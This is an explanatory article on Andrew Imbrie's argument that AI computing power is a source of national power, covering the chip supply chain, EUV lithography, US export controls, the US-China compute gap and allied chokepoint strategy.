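# Andrew Imbrie on computing power, semiconductors and export controls in AI competition

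## Who is Andrew Imbrie, and how are AI chips made?

Andrew Imbrie is an American scholar of international security and a former US official who writes about how artificial intelligence affects the balance of power between states. He argues that computing power, or "compute" (the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems), is one of the foundations of national strength, and that the United States and a few democratic allies control the chokepoints in the supply chain for advanced AI chips. He advises them to use this control jointly and sparingly.

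Imbrie came to the subject from diplomacy. According to Georgetown University, he served from 2013 to 2017 on the State Department's policy planning staff, its in-house strategy office, and as a speechwriter to Secretary of State John Kerry. He later became a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown research centre, where he advised the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to recommend policy. He then returned to government as senior adviser on cyber and emerging technology at the US Mission to the United Nations. He now teaches at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service.

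Three policy papers and two books by Imbrie bear on chips and alliances: *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (January 2020, with Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai), *Agile Alliances* (February 2020, with Ryan Fedasiuk, Catherine Aiken, Tarun Chhabra and Husanjot Chahal), *Untangling the Web* (April 2020, with Fedasiuk), *Power on the Precipice* (2020, his alone) and *The New Fire* (2022, with Ben Buchanan). When *The New Fire* appeared, Imbrie worked at the State Department and Buchanan at the White House science office. They finished it before entering government, according to an author note reproduced by the bookseller Abbey's, so the book gives their own views and not the Biden administration's. It also predates the American chip rules of October 2022.

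### Training and inference

Compute is one of three inputs in what Imbrie and Buchanan call the AI triad, along with data and algorithms. An AI system needs it for both training and inference. In training, a developer runs a model over a very large body of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. CSET's report *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020) estimated that training a leading system could take up to a month of computing time and cost up to $100 million. Inference is the use of the finished model. Each time someone asks a chatbot a question, chips run the trained model on that question. Inference costs little per question, but unlike the cost of training, this cost recurs for as long as people use the system.

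Both jobs consist of huge numbers of identical, independent calculations. A general-purpose processor, like the one in a laptop, works through its instructions largely in sequence. An AI chip performs many calculations at once and at lower numerical precision, which takes fewer transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing). CSET estimated that this makes AI chips tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient at these jobs than general-purpose processors. A thousandfold advantage equals about 26 years of the improvement that general-purpose processors used to gain from shrinking transistors.

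Most AI chips are either graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed to draw images on screens, or custom chips built only for AI, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

### Design

Nvidia's Vera Rubin, one of the most advanced AI chips of 2026, begins as a set of files. Engineers specify what the chip must do, design its logic as a set of connected components, turn that design into a physical layout, and test the layout in simulation before manufacturing begins. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a CSET study in which Imbrie had no part, describes these steps. Engineers could draw a chip by hand until the 1970s, but a modern chip holds billions of transistors, and designers depend on specialised software to place them. Three suppliers, Cadence, Synopsys and the Siemens subsidiary Mentor Graphics, held about 70 percent of the market for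 that software in 2021, according to CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*. Many designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, especially from Arm in Britain.

Nvidia, like its American rival AMD, designs and sells chips but pays another firm to make them, and it owns no chip factories. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI compute and that Google's and Amazon's supply much of the rest. Google works with the American chip company Broadcom on its TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Meta and Microsoft also have custom chips, but in far smaller numbers, according to Epoch AI. Huawei is the main Chinese chip designer.

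Few firms survive at this stage because a chip costs roughly the same to design whether it sells a thousand copies or a million. Khan and colleagues observed that few highly specialised AI chips had reached wide sale, since their markets were often too small to recover their development costs. Google and Amazon can avoid this problem because they are the main users of the chips they design. Even so, design is probably the easiest of the advanced stages for a newcomer to enter. Lin points out in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that software and intellectual property are easier to transfer and use than heavy machinery, and that China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries all have meaningful shares of the wider market for designing logic chips, which perform calculations.

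### Manufacturing equipment

A factory needs machines to make the Vera Rubin, and a handful of companies sell the most important ones. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML of the Netherlands first, with $27.5 billion of a $136.2 billion market. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan complete the top five.

Those totals understate the concentration, because each firm dominates particular machines. In the data Lin used, now several years old, Applied Materials and Lam Research together held 91 percent of the market for one important type of deposition tool, which lays thin films on the silicon. Two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, held 96 percent of the market for the machines that coat the silicon with light-sensitive chemicals.

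The extreme case is photolithography, the step that prints circuit patterns with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, and the finest commercial process uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. heise online's *Lithography systems* reported in early 2026 that an ordinary EUV machine costs €170 million to €200 million and the newest type about €350 million.

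ASML became the only maker of EUV lithography machines by accumulating know-how over many years. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own account, traces the idea to Hiroo Kinoshita, a Japanese researcher who projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, when others in his field were sceptical. ASML started its EUV programme in 1997 and once expected volume production in 2006, but that year it shipped prototypes. The first commercial product containing EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, came out in 2019.

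Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air, so the whole process has to run in a vacuum. To produce the light, the machine hits a droplet of molten tin twice with a laser, turning it into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun, and repeats this 50,000 times a second. The German firm ZEISS makes the optics. The light source came from Cymer of San Diego, which ASML bought in 2013. Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the future customers, helped pay for the research.

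A rival would have to repeat all this while ASML kept improving its machines. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research in one year and had 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The rival would also be entering a market of only a few dozen machines a year, judging by ASML's output of about 40 in the period before 2022. Other chipmaking tools are easier to develop. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* shows that Chinese toolmakers gained ground in etching, deposition and polishing between 2019 and 2024, though lithography still holds them back.

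### Fabrication

Nvidia sends its finished design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest of the foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. A supplier slices a cylinder of silicon into discs called wafers, and the factory, or "fab", builds the chip up on a wafer in layers. A deposition tool adds a film of material, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, and the light dissolves the resist wherever it falls. Etching tools carve that pattern into the film underneath. The fab strips off the remaining resist, flattens the surface and begins the next layer, of which there may be dozens. Inspection machines check for faults throughout, because one speck of dust can destroy a chip.

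The industry calls each generation of this process a "node" and labels it in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer nodes. Each new node fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as the last. TSMC makes both the Vera Rubin and Google's latest TPU at its 3-nanometre node and fabricates roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

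Only Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States compete with TSMC in making the most advanced chips. Both brought 2-nanometre chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, and TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* did not expect TSMC's first such device until the third. Being early has not yet won them many customers. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC's share of world foundry revenue at 75 percent in the third quarter, up two percentage points from the second, compared with 6 percent for Samsung and 5 percent for China's SMIC. Samsung's remaining difficulty is yield, the share of working chips on each wafer.

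*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) gives three reasons why so few companies can make a profit at the leading edge: rising costs, economies of scale and the clustering of know-how. These factors reinforce one another. The cost of a fab rises steeply with each node, so only a firm with very large orders can afford the next one, and the firm with the most orders also gets the most practice at raising its yield. GlobalFoundries, the leading foundry company with fabs in the United States, stopped pursuing smaller nodes in 2018 and stayed at 12 nanometres.

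Investment in chipmaking also takes years to produce results. CNAS reports that a new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, and that customers have already booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. TSMC is expanding some production into the United States. Its first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometre chips, and the company plans five more there as part of a $165 billion investment.

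Besides a processor, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that feed the processor data quickly enough to keep it busy. This matters most in inference. Three firms make nearly all of the world's working memory: Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In the 1990s there were more than 20 significant producers. CNAS attributes the decline to the timing of investment. Firms all build new fabs when prices are high, the fabs open years later into a glut, and the weaker firms go bankrupt.

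In the last step, packaging, TSMC or a contractor joins the processor and memory on one base. Assembly and packaging used to be the low-skill part of the business, and China is strong in ordinary assembly and packaging. The advanced packaging that AI chips require is largely TSMC's own technology.

### Installation in a data centre

The finished chips go to a data centre, which houses thousands of them and has the power, cooling and networking to run them as one machine. The orders for Vera Rubin came from OpenAI, Google and other American firms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equal to some 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2023 model. It puts the combined share of Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 percent, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, and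 the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad, so their real access is somewhat greater.

Cost again explains why there are so few owners. CNAS reports that the same five American companies plan to spend almost $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. The largest single AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own chips has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

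### Export licences and the Entity List

Governments act on this chain mainly through export controls, the rules on what firms may sell abroad. An export licence is official permission to ship a particular item to a particular foreign buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technical knowledge need a licence, and for which destinations. The seller applies, naming the item, the customer and the intended use. Commerce consults other departments, including State and Defense, then approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. For some goods, the bureau announces in advance that it will normally refuse, which is called a presumption of denial.

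Licensing can allow trade as well as block it. In January 2026, it again gave Nvidia a way to sell its H200, an older AI chip, to China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

The same bureau uses the Entity List to restrict exports to particular foreign companies, institutes and individuals whose activities the US government judges contrary to its national security or foreign policy. A supplier needs a licence to send them American goods, often including ordinary products that it could ship to another firm in the same city without one. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and SMIC since 2020. A listing does not freeze a company's assets or stop Americans from buying its products.

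US law can apply to a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer, even if the chip never enters the United States. Washington claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if they were produced with American software or equipment, and every advanced fab uses American equipment. Renting chips is harder to control because a licence governs a shipment, and a Chinese company that uses chips in another country's data centre over the internet receives no shipment. In January 2026 members of Congress were still discussing whether to restrict that kind of access.

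## Why does Imbrie treat computing power as a source of national power?

Imbrie argues that a country needs an input its rivals cannot quickly copy if it wants a lasting lead in AI, and that advanced chips are harder to copy than data or algorithms. In *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) compared the United States and China under twelve headings, from chips and data to universities and military strength. The comparison mattered to them partly because military uses of AI could shift the balance of power between states.

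### Data, algorithms and chips in the 2020 brief

Imbrie and colleagues concluded that neither China nor the United States had a general advantage in data. China had more than 800 million mobile internet users, and one forecast put its share of the world's data at up to 30 percent by 2030. But they thought such totals were too crude to show which country was ahead, because the value of data depends on the task. WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payments app, collects unusually detailed records of its users. The most valuable American technology companies earn most of their revenue abroad, so their users are more varied. The US military gathers data from sensors around the world, although much of it sits in separate systems or in unusable form. Imbrie and colleagues added that large datasets might come to matter less, since DeepMind's AlphaZero had mastered board games by playing against itself.

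American-owned companies had done most of the pioneering work on algorithms and built the main software toolkits, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. But researchers published their methods and gave the toolkits away, so Chinese firms could build on both. Baidu's language system ERNIE had already achieved the highest score yet on one assessment. Imbrie and colleagues therefore expected algorithms to give neither side a lasting advantage.

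A chip industry takes decades to build, whereas anyone can read a published algorithm. Each stage of chip production requires its own expertise, which China had struggled to acquire with state money. Government-led efforts in the 1990s failed to create chipmakers that could keep up with foreign leaders. Nearly 20 years after Chinese officials set out to develop a competitor to the x86 processor, the design used in most personal computers, the Chinese versions were still far behind. American firms had nearly half of the $469 billion world chip market in 2018, and most of the other essential suppliers were in allied countries or Taiwan. The United States used this position in October 2018, when it cut the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua off from vital equipment and virtually forced it to halt production.

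Imbrie and colleagues called this a major strength "in the near term" but doubted that it would last without effort. Manufacturing had moved to East Asia, which weakened American control over the most advanced chips. China reportedly planned to invest more than $100 billion over a decade. The steady shrinking of transistors was also ending, which would slow the leader and make it easier to catch. Huawei and Alibaba already had their own AI chips, but Chinese designs had succeeded mainly in inference, and developers still trained their models on Nvidia's GPUs.

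Besides chips, their list of American strengths included top talent and basic research. They cited a Tsinghua University count of 28,536 AI specialists in the United States and 18,232 in China in late 2017. The gap was much wider among the most-cited researchers, at 5,518 to 977. This lead depended on immigration, because most computer scientists and electrical engineers working in America were foreign-born. Imbrie's former colleagues at CSET later gave talent even more weight. *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* drew on a survey of more than 400 AI researchers and concluded that talent was probably a bigger constraint than compute for most of them.

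### The AI triad and *The New Fire*

Buchanan introduced the name "AI triad" for data, algorithms and compute in CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, and noted that computer scientists had long used the same three-part division. He summarized the triad in one sentence, writing that machine learning systems "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data."

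Buchanan uses GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI, as an example. OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed an algorithm with around 175 billion adjustable numbers to predict the next word in a sentence, then ran it on high-performance computers for days. In one case, 88 percent of readers found GPT-3's writing convincingly human. A rival could have collected similar text and studied the same methods, but would still have needed high-performance computers.

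In *The US has artificial intelligence competition all wrong* (2020), a *Foreign Affairs* article, Buchanan made the geopolitical point more strongly than the brief had. He argued that compute gave the United States and its allies a structural advantage over countries with plenty of data but weaker electronics industries. He thought policymakers had neglected compute because most people take it for granted. In the opening, which CSET reproduces on its website, he calls advanced compute "a powerful point of leverage between nations."

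*The New Fire* (Buchanan and Imbrie, 2022) builds its argument on the triad of data, algorithms and compute. It opens with a chapter on each, then turns to invention, weapons, hacking and disinformation. Buchanan and Imbrie call the three inputs "sparks", a metaphor that suggests growth, and ask whether any other force could be "so essentially defined by the exponential growth of its core components" (quoted in Frank Diana's 2022 review, also titled *The New Fire*). If the inputs grow this way, a stockpile of chips soon loses its value, and the advantage goes to whoever can keep buying new ones.

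Researchers at CSET noted that the amount of computing power used for record-breaking models doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, or grew more than elevenfold a year. They thought this trend was unsustainable because of cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulties.

Imbrie acknowledged this doubt in *Humans Lead the 'AI Triad'*, a Bocconi University interview about the book's 2024 Italian edition, where he mentioned the debate over whether more data and compute were bringing diminishing returns. He added that all three inputs depend on people, who design the technology and choose how to use it. *The New Fire*, Ringquist's (2024) review in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, found the same theme throughout the book, that technology shapes society but human choices also shape technology. On this view, compute gives a government options but doesn't guarantee that it will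 use them well.

### How large is the gap between the United States and China?

Published estimates of the American lead range from threefold to more than tenfold, largely because they measure different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States had about three times as many AI chips as China in early 2025, and a larger lead in compute because the American chips were faster. IFP, a Washington think tank, put the American advantage in AI supercomputing capacity at about fivefold later that year. Epoch AI's ownership figures imply a wider gap of roughly fourteen to one between the five largest American owners and all Chinese companies combined, though smuggled and rented chips narrow it in practice.

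Chinese production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot obtain foreign memory chips. The Chinese business outlet 巨潮WAVE (2026) reports in *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* ("The computing-power problem in the US-Chinese AI contest") that domestic chips are still used mainly for inference and only marginally for training. Imbrie and colleagues saw the same division in 2020.

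CSIS questioned whether national totals of computing power matter. It argued that a country needs enough chips in one place for at least one of its laboratories to match the best American models, and that China could do this with far less total computing power than the United States. The largest American training runs in early 2025 used about 100,000 GPUs, a number that CSIS thought China could assemble.

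By number of processors, China has since done so with its own chips. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, describes a cluster of 100,000 domestic AI processors in Zhengzhou that had been running for more than a month by late August. But the number of processors doesn't measure their speed, and the American sites have since grown. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, compares sites by capacity, and by that measure Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is far behind Colossus 2. The threshold CSIS had in mind keeps rising, which makes it harder for China to stay above it.

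A gap in compute adds to national power only if more compute still produces better AI, and the behaviour of American companies suggests that it does. CNAS found in May 2026 that chip production had become the binding constraint on the AI buildout, with demand still growing exponentially. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently expanded their compute faster than the world has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that they cannot do this indefinitely, and that rapid growth in model capabilities could slow once their expansion depends on total chip production. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) reached a conclusion close to Imbrie's in *The Compute Coalition*, arguing that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

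Compute also requires electricity, which is not in the triad or among the twelve headings of the 2020 brief. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's huge power construction programme could help it narrow the gap. Li goes further, suggesting that electricity may be one of the biggest deciding factors. Cheap power lets a country run less efficient chips in larger numbers, but it cannot replace chips the country is unable to make or buy. For now, it therefore probably helps China less than the size of the construction programme suggests.

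### DeepSeek and the efficiency objection

The best-known challenge to the compute argument came from DeepSeek, a Chinese startup. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. DeepSeek announced a comparable model, R1, two months later. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes the shock that a little-known Chinese company was the first of OpenAI's competitors to produce such a model, and at a fraction of the compute cost. Many commentators concluded that a country could compete at the frontier without huge numbers of the best chips.

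DeepSeek's engineers had worked around the limits of their hardware. They used Nvidia's H800, a chip they could legally buy but that exchanged data with other chips more slowly. According to ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, they assigned 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to managing this traffic. To do so, they programmed the chips at a lower level than Nvidia's standard software.

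This episode supports one part of Imbrie's reasoning and challenges another. He and his co-authors had predicted that algorithms would spread too easily to give anyone a lasting lead, and OpenAI's new method reached a Chinese competitor within months. But algorithms can also substitute for chips. If good methods spread freely and each reduces the compute a model needs, a lead in chips gives a country a shorter lead in AI.

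CNAS calculated in 2024 that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability was falling by a factor of about 1,000 every five years, or roughly four every year. At that rate, many others will soon be able to afford to build what only the richest laboratory can build today.

Supporters of the compute argument reply that the richest laboratory benefits from the same savings. Suppose one country has ten times as many chips as another, and both learn a method that halves the compute needed for training. The country with fewer chips can now build a model that was beyond it, but the other can build a model twice as demanding as before. Efficiency therefore erodes a monopoly on any particular capability, but the ratio of computing capacity between the two countries is still ten to one. CNAS adds that part of the fall in cost comes from better hardware, so a country without access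 to new chips benefits less.

If costs fall fourfold a year for everyone and capability depends on compute alone, a country with a fourteenth of America's compute would trail it by a little under two years. China's actual lag seems shorter. 巨潮WAVE cites research that places DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it calls China's strongest model, about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so others can download and run the models.

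On the same rough arithmetic, an eight-month lag corresponds to only a two-and-a-half-fold disadvantage in compute. Several factors could explain the difference. Much of the world's AI compute, including much of America's, does not go to the laboratories that train the leading models. Chinese companies can concentrate what they have on a few projects, as CSIS suggested. They also save compute through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The American lead still has value, but eight months is modest for such a large advantage in hardware.

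The lead may count for more once people start using the models. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a discussion with the chip historian Chris Miller and the compute researcher Lennart Heim, one participant pointed out that the leading systems of the time needed only about 20,000 chips for training. Future ones might need millions, which could widen the gap again. He also asked whether China had enough compute to serve large numbers of users. According to Li's article, the Zhengzhou cluster could meet 5 to 10 percent of China's current demand if it did nothing else. At that rate, ten to twenty such clusters would cover all of it, but demand is growing and Chinese firms also need chips for training. IFP reported in 2025 that those firms repeatedly called the chip shortage their greatest bottleneck.

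### Imbrie's later work on system-level innovation

After DeepSeek's breakthrough, Imbrie took up the efficiency question himself in *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025). He and Schiestle study what they call compound AI systems, which combine at least one model with other components, such as a search tool or a program that rewrites the user's question. Engineers can use these components to get better results from a model without retraining it. In "system-to-model innovation", a developer builds such an improvement into the next model.

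One of their examples is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It used one neural network to judge positions and another to propose moves. DeepMind then merged the two networks in AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. The new program beat its predecessor 100 games to none, and its better design let it run on 4 of Google's TPUs instead of the 48 AlphaGo had used.

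Reasoning models have a similar origin. Users found that a language model gave better answers when they asked it to think step by step, and OpenAI trained o1 to do this by default. o1 also performed better when it had longer to think, which shifted some of the demand for compute from training to inference. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, suggested that a company could get the same performance by raising the cost of each query from 1 cent to 15 cents instead of raising its training budget from $1 billion to $10 billion. Schiestle and Imbrie note that heavy use could erode the saving. On Brown's figures, it would disappear after about 64 billion queries.

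This work qualifies Imbrie's earlier view. He and Schiestle argue that progress can come from startups, universities and companies outside the leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, and that governments should track innovations that reduce the need for compute. They also take a broader view of how AI produces national power. It can give a military new weapons and ways of fighting, or raise productivity and so pay for military strength over the long run. On the second route, they cite historical research suggesting that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy than from inventing it first. A government that looked only at the largest training clusters could therefore misjudge which country was ahead.

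Schiestle and Imbrie still consider chips important. They call scaling critical to recent advances and suggest that the shift to inference may even strengthen the case for export controls on AI chips. They also want the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power, to provide more of it for inference as well as training, so that people outside the biggest companies can build on existing models.

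## Which chokepoints did Imbrie want the United States and its allies to use, and how?

Imbrie wanted the United States to work with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips, while continuing to sell China the chips themselves. *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020) lists this plan as the third of its ten initiatives, "Exploit hardware chokepoints". Semiconductors were then China's largest import, at more than $260 billion a year, one and a half times its spending on foreign oil. China made older chips in large quantities but couldn't make leading-edge ones.

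Imbrie and colleagues proposed that the United States work with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict photolithography equipment, and with Japan to restrict the tools for deposition, etching and process control. The United States would then agree with Taiwan and South Korea on the terms for exporting leading-edge AI chips to China, since American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms owned every factory that made such chips at scale. The proposal did not specify how many chips China should get, how powerful they should be or who could buy them.

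Their aim was "maintaining China's dependence on imports of AI chips". A country that has to import its chips can be cut off later, and in the meantime it pays allied companies for them. A complete ban would use up that leverage at once and give Chinese chipmakers a captive market. Khan stated the same aim a year later. If compute is a source of national power, the drawback is that every chip sold to China adds to Chinese compute.

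### Khan's case for restricting equipment

The technical basis for the plan came from Saif Khan, a CSET researcher whom Imbrie and his co-authors cite. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, called photolithography equipment the primary chokepoint and the other three types of tool secondary ones. ASML was the only maker of EUV machines. Its only rival in the previous generation of machines, argon fluoride immersion tools, was Nikon of Japan. Those tools print chips from the 45-nanometre node down to 7. The Dutch and Japanese governments could therefore deny China both generations of equipment.

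Leading AI chips had to be made at 16 nanometres or smaller. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, could already produce at 14 nanometres, but only with imported machines. Khan estimated that without American, Dutch and Japanese equipment, Chinese factories would eventually be limited to 90 nanometres at best.

American and international control lists already covered lithography tools for 45 nanometres and below, but governments often granted licences. Khan suggested refusing most or all of them. He would have set the limit at 45 or 65 nanometres and no higher, because the Chinese toolmaker SMEE was already developing 90-nanometre machines and a wider ban would have encouraged buyers to switch to SMEE. If the Dutch stayed out, the United States and Japan could still restrict the secondary tools.

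Khan also forecast that China would very likely fail to build a competitive photolithography industry within a decade, because it lacked skilled workers, the technology was extremely complex, and the established firms had the advantages of monopolists. He thought the bottleneck was know-how, which engineers acquire only by doing the work and which money and blueprints can't replace. He called the analysis preliminary and said it was unclear how long China would need to acquire that know-how if it made a concerted effort.

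So far the forecast looks right, though perhaps only narrowly. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine. According to CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), it would not be commercially viable until 2030 at the earliest, just after Khan's decade ends. But China has not needed EUV to make useful AI chips. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Fedasiuk, who was one of Imbrie's co-authors in 2020, and Torres report that Chinese firms are starting to make near-frontier chips with several hundred older machines. The immersion tools that Khan had wanted to restrict are of this older type.

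### Would the allies agree?

Imbrie and colleagues chose six "optimal partners" for the initiative and compared their chip trade and manufacturing capacity. The figures below come from their report and describe the industry shortly before 2020.

| | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan | Israel | Singapore | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of chip exports | $170 billion | $104 billion | $26.5 billion | $2.2 billion | $115 billion | $5.3 billion |
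| Share of those exports going to China | 47.8% | 51.5% | 37.0% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| Share going to the United States | 2.3% | 1.7% | 4.5% | 17.0% | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| Share of world logic-chip capacity | 35.6% | 7.4% | 6.4% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Same share, adjusted for quality | 69.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Makes lithography tools for 130 nm and below | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
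| Has factories at 22 nm and below | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

The adjustment for quality counts transistors instead of wafers. A wafer from an advanced factory holds far more transistors than one from an old factory, so Taiwan's share nearly doubles while Japan's falls almost to zero. On this measure, Taiwan had more than two-thirds of the world's logic chip capacity.

Imbrie and colleagues reasoned that a country might be more willing to join export controls if the United States bought a large share of its chips. By that test, Taiwan and South Korea, whose support an agreement on finished chips would need, were among the least likely to want one. Taiwan sold about 21 times as many chips by value to China as to the United States, and South Korea about 30 times as many. Israel looks the most willing, but its chip exports were tiny by comparison.

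This comparison is a crude measure of willingness. It doesn't account for chips that go to China only for assembly into American companies' products, or for Taiwan's reliance on the United States for its security. It also has no figures on equipment exports, so it reveals little about the Netherlands, whose importance lies in its machines.

A partial test came soon after, in May 2020, when Washington restricted the supply to Huawei of chips made with American technology. TSMC had good reason to resist, since Huawei had provided about 10 to 15 percent of its business in 2019, according to Counterpoint Research. But TSMC stopped taking new orders for Huawei's Kirin phone chips on May 15 and said it would ship nothing to Huawei after a grace period ended in September, the Taipei Times (2020) reported. The test was only partial because a company obeying an American rule is different from the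 Taiwanese government choosing to join one. Taiwan later imposed its own controls on Huawei and SMIC, the subject of TechInsights' *Taiwan's Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC*.

Imbrie and his co-authors also surveyed allied officials, including a question about tighter rules on trade in chipmaking equipment. Fifteen officials from eleven countries and the European Union completed the survey. Half were unsure whether their country was considering such rules, and five thought it unlikely. Only the Italian and South Korean respondents called it somewhat likely. The survey did not cover Taiwan, and the Netherlands is listed elsewhere in the results as having given no response. The survey therefore provided no evidence that the Dutch would cooperate, although the plan depended on them.

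There was also no obvious forum for the negotiations. Imbrie and colleagues suggested five, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. It decides by consensus, and its members include Russia but not Taiwan, Israel or Singapore. A smaller group of chip-producing countries would probably have been more practical.

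*Agile Alliances* puts Taiwan's share of China's semiconductor imports at 30 percent in the text but 39 percent in the comparison of partners. Imbrie and colleagues don't explain the difference, which probably comes from using different totals. Their trade figures imply that Taiwan sold China about $81 billion of chips, which is 31 percent of China's $260 billion in semiconductor imports. The 39 percent figure implies a total of about $208 billion, perhaps because it counts only integrated circuits, not simpler devices.

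### Fujian Jinhua and the warnings about overuse

The export restrictions on Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed maker of memory chips, showed how much damage a chokepoint could do. The US Department of Commerce put the company on the Entity List in *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), arguing that Jinhua was close to completing a large amount of new production capacity, probably with American technology, and that this threatened the long-term viability of American suppliers. Jinhua's $6 billion plant was within months of full-scale production, according to Air Freight News. A factory at that stage is especially vulnerable because it still depends on its suppliers to get the production line working. Fortune's *The Trump Administration Has Blocked Exports to Another Big Chinese Tech Firm* (2018) compared the measure to an earlier ban that had brought the telecoms company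 ZTE to a virtual standstill.

In February 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted Jinhua of economic espionage, the South China Morning Post reported, because prosecutors had failed to prove that it misappropriated data from the American chipmaker Micron. The Commerce Department did not need that proof to list Jinhua, because it can list a company that poses a significant risk to national security. This lets the department act quickly, but it also lets it cripple a company over conduct that the government later fails to prove in court.

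In the January 2020 brief, Imbrie and colleagues cited Jinhua as an example of American leverage but warned against using that leverage too freely. American companies depended on Chinese customers, so aggressively trying to contain China's technology industry would damage them considerably. Over time, too many controls could help foreign competitors or lead American companies to move operations abroad.

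According to Khan, Applied Materials earned 30 percent of its revenue in China, and Lam Research and KLA 16 percent each. These companies could lose sales even if governments restricted only Dutch and Japanese lithography machines, because a factory that can't print circuits doesn't need tools to etch them. Khan also pointed out that American satellite controls had already led companies to shift operations to countries without such rules.

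China's response was another reason for caution. When the United States had acted alone and substitutes were available, China had typically found a workaround quickly. It had also become more determined to develop its own technology since the United States restricted Huawei and ZTE. *Agile Alliances* draws a parallel with finance. The United States had used SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, to strengthen sanctions on Iran, and China was now exploring alternatives to SWIFT.

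These warnings are a reason to keep the list of controls short and limit it to items that only the United States and its allies can supply, such as lithography machines, leaving out ordinary components, which Huawei could buy elsewhere.

### The US-content threshold

The January brief also mentioned a proposal to extend American control over goods made abroad. Under the existing rule, the United States could require a licence for many foreign-made products shipped to China if controlled American content made up more than 25 percent of their value. The Commerce Department was considering lowering the threshold to 10 percent. The South China Morning Post reported in *Trump administration said to be moving toward blocking more tech sales* that the draft applied only to exports to Huawei.

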